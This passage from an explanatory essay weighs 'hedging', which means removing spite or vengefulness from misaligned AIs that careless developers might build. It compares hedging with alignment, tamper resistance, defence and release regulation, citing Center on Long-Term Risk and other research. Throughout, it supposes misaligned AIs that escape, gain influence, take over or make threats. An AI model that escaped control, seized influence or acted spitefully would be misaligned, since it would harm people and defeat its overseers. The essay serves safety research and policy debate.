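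Hedging is worth most on the third view. If a vengeful AI would produce a future worth −50 and an indifferent one a future worth 0, removing vengefulness gains 50 points, half the difference between an empty universe and the best one. If every misaligned AI would produce a future worth about 0, removing vengefulness gains nothing when such an AI rules alone, though it could still help when the AI has to share the world with aligned ones. If a misaligned AI would already produce a fairly good future, both hedging and alignment are less urgent.

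People who do this work, such as researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, tend to give great weight to the third possibility. Someone who cares as much about creating happiness as about preventing suffering could agree with them about every fact and still give hedging a lower priority.

Hedging against spite also achieves nothing if the AI would not have been spiteful anyway. If only one misaligned AI in 20 would have been spiteful, a perfect method of removing spite would help in only that one case. Macé and colleagues say they would change their view of the work's importance if they learned how likely ordinary training is to produce spite, which could depend, for instance, on whether developers select AIs by how well they perform against one another.

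### Other uses of the effort

A researcher who could do hedging work could instead address the problem of careless developers in other ways. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, advises governments and charities on which alignment work to support. It points out that much of this work makes AI more useful as well as safer. For example, developers have used training on human feedback to make models decline harmful requests and to make them better at summarising text. Companies will pay for work that improves their products, so a charity that funds it may only replace money the companies would have spent themselves.

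Guest and colleagues therefore recommend work that reduces large risks a lot relative to how much it improves the product. They give three reasons to expect companies to neglect it. A company that spends more on safety than its rivals is at a competitive disadvantage. It is easier to see that a model has become more capable than that it has become less dangerous. And a company may keep much of the profit from its AI while bearing only a small part of the damage from a catastrophe.

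Hedging does well by this standard, because hardly any customer will pay extra for an AI that would be less vengeful if it escaped. The field is also small. The Center on Long-Term Risk was seeking just $400,000 in donations to meet its target budget for 2026. A few more researchers could noticeably help a field this small, but only if the problem can be solved. If their work had little reach, that would limit what they could achieve, however few people were already working on the problem.

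#### Alignment methods for weaker developers

An optimist believes the leading labs will have a working alignment method. Packaging it so that small companies can use it would make it less likely that anyone builds a misaligned AI. Guest and colleagues' argument for outside funding applies here too, since a leading lab has little commercial reason to improve its competitors' products.

Every route that could carry a hedging trait, such as a lack of spite, to a careless developer's AI could also carry good behaviour in general. Open models and shared datasets are two such routes. If both arrived intact, nobody would choose the hedging trait, because an aligned AI is much better than a misaligned one without spite. Hedging has an advantage only if a simple trait survives treatment that destroys alignment. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, good habits did not survive such treatment, and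 nobody knows whether a lack of spite would.

Spreading a method that only partly works could do harm, which Guest and colleagues call the dangerous valley problem. Suppose a developer would gain 10 from releasing an AI and lose 20 in a catastrophe, while society as a whole would gain 30 from the release and lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. The developer will release the AI if the chance of catastrophe is below 50%, but society benefits only if it is below 3%. A method that reduces the chance from 60% to 20% leads the developer to release an AI it would otherwise have held back, which raises the risk to society from zero to 20%.

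This assumes the developer knows the risk. A developer that wrongly believed the original 60% risk was close to zero would have released its AI anyway, so the method would cut the danger by two-thirds. Partial methods therefore help with developers who don't understand the danger, but may do harm with those who understand it and care mainly about themselves. Most of the developers in the claim don't understand the danger.

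Good alignment methods would also help malicious developers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that some research might in principle avoid this, such as work on AIs that follow rules of behaviour instead of making plans. An AI's lack of spite is less useful to a criminal than its obedience, which gives hedging a modest advantage.

#### Tamper resistance, defence and rules on release

Tamper resistance would complement hedging, since any technique that kept a good trait in place through later training would help hedging reach more models. For this purpose, research on keeping dispositions from being lost by accident would be more useful than another attempt to stop criminals from removing refusals.

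Defence reduces the chance that a misaligned AI gains influence, and it requires nothing from the developer who made the AI. If hedging had a 5% chance of shaping a misaligned AI, and averted half the loss when it did, it would reduce the expected loss from careless developers by 2.5%. Defenders would achieve the same by lowering the chance that such an AI gains influence from 5% to just under 4.9%. Better network security and faster vaccines would also protect people from criminals with obedient AIs. But defence is expensive, and companies and governments already spend heavily on parts of it, so one more researcher may change very little.

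Rules on release could reduce both the number of dangerous systems and their influence. Guest and colleagues suggest that governments license the development and deployment of risky AI, and that companies protect their model weights well enough to keep reckless people from stealing them. They also want developers to be able to restrict or withdraw a system after release, which isn't possible once the weights are published. They acknowledge that some of their proposals, such as limiting access to large computing clusters, could concentrate power.

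Rules can conflict with hedging. If governments stopped companies from publishing strong models, careless developers would lose the models from which their AIs would most likely inherit good traits. That is a poor reason to oppose the rules, because those developers would also have weaker AIs. But anyone who expects strict rules should put less effort into improving open models and more into public data.

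### Distraction, delay and excuses

Hedging could draw talented people away from alignment, where a very small improvement at the leading labs could do as much good. Suppose a complete and successful hedging programme averts a tenth of the loss whenever it has shaped an influential misaligned AI. Given the optimist's total of 0.0092, the programme is then worth about 0.0009 of everything at stake. Reducing the chance of failure at the leading labs from 5% to 4.8% would be worth slightly more, about 0.001.

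This is a good argument against moving a large part of the alignment field into hedging, but it is less persuasive against moving a few people. An optimist expects the leading labs to succeed largely without her help, so she should expect one more alignment researcher there to make little difference.

Some of the work serves both purposes. In his Forethought article, Finnveden hopes research on how training shapes an AI's character will find kinds of training that often make AIs willing to accept correction, which would help alignment directly. The Center on Long-Term Risk now studies how spitefulness, sadism and a tendency to punish emerge in language models. Its *Measurement Research Agenda* also covers tendencies to make large threats and escalate conflicts. A leading lab would want to know about any of these in a model it was about to release, even if it wasn't worried about careless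 developers.

An optimist might prefer to wait, because if the leading labs succeed, they will have aligned AIs that could study hedging much faster than people can. This is a serious objection to theoretical work that can be done at any time, but a weaker one to work that has to be done early. A misaligned AI might appear before the aligned AIs have made much progress, and nobody can add a trait to an open model after thousands of companies have downloaded it. Experiments on which traits survive retraining are also worth doing early, because a negative result would keep others from spending time on traits that don't last.

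Hedging might also give a careless developer an excuse to release an unsafe AI. The developer could announce that its AI has no spite and will accept small payments, and imply that this makes it safe. Guest and colleagues warn that alignment work can create a similar false sense of security. They also warn about "safety-washing", in which companies do work that looks like safety work but doesn't reduce the danger. The dangerous valley could appear here too, since a developer that expects a milder catastrophe has less reason to be cautious. Regulators can limit this by giving no credit for hedging when they decide whether a system is safe to deploy. Researchers can help by saying plainly that an AI without spite may still take over.

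Removing spite could also backfire if competitors exploited aligned AIs that lacked it. Work on "safe Pareto improvements" might protect aligned AIs without this drawback. These are changes to how parties bargain that leave nobody worse off than they would have been otherwise, and they are one of the Center on Long-Term Risk's two main subjects, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*. For example, developers could give an AI a surrogate goal, so that it treats a threat to do something harmless, such as running simulations of clouds, exactly as it would treat a threat against the people it serves. If bargaining fails and the other side carries out its threat, it wastes its computing power and hurts nobody.

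This isn't strictly hedging, because the AI that receives the surrogate goal is aligned, but it may suit an optimist better. The leading labs could adopt it themselves, and its benefits wouldn't depend on reaching a careless developer. However, an AI making threats will target the surrogate goal only if it is convinced that this works as well as threatening people. Researchers don't yet know when such a goal would be credible, especially while humans can still overrule the AI that has it.
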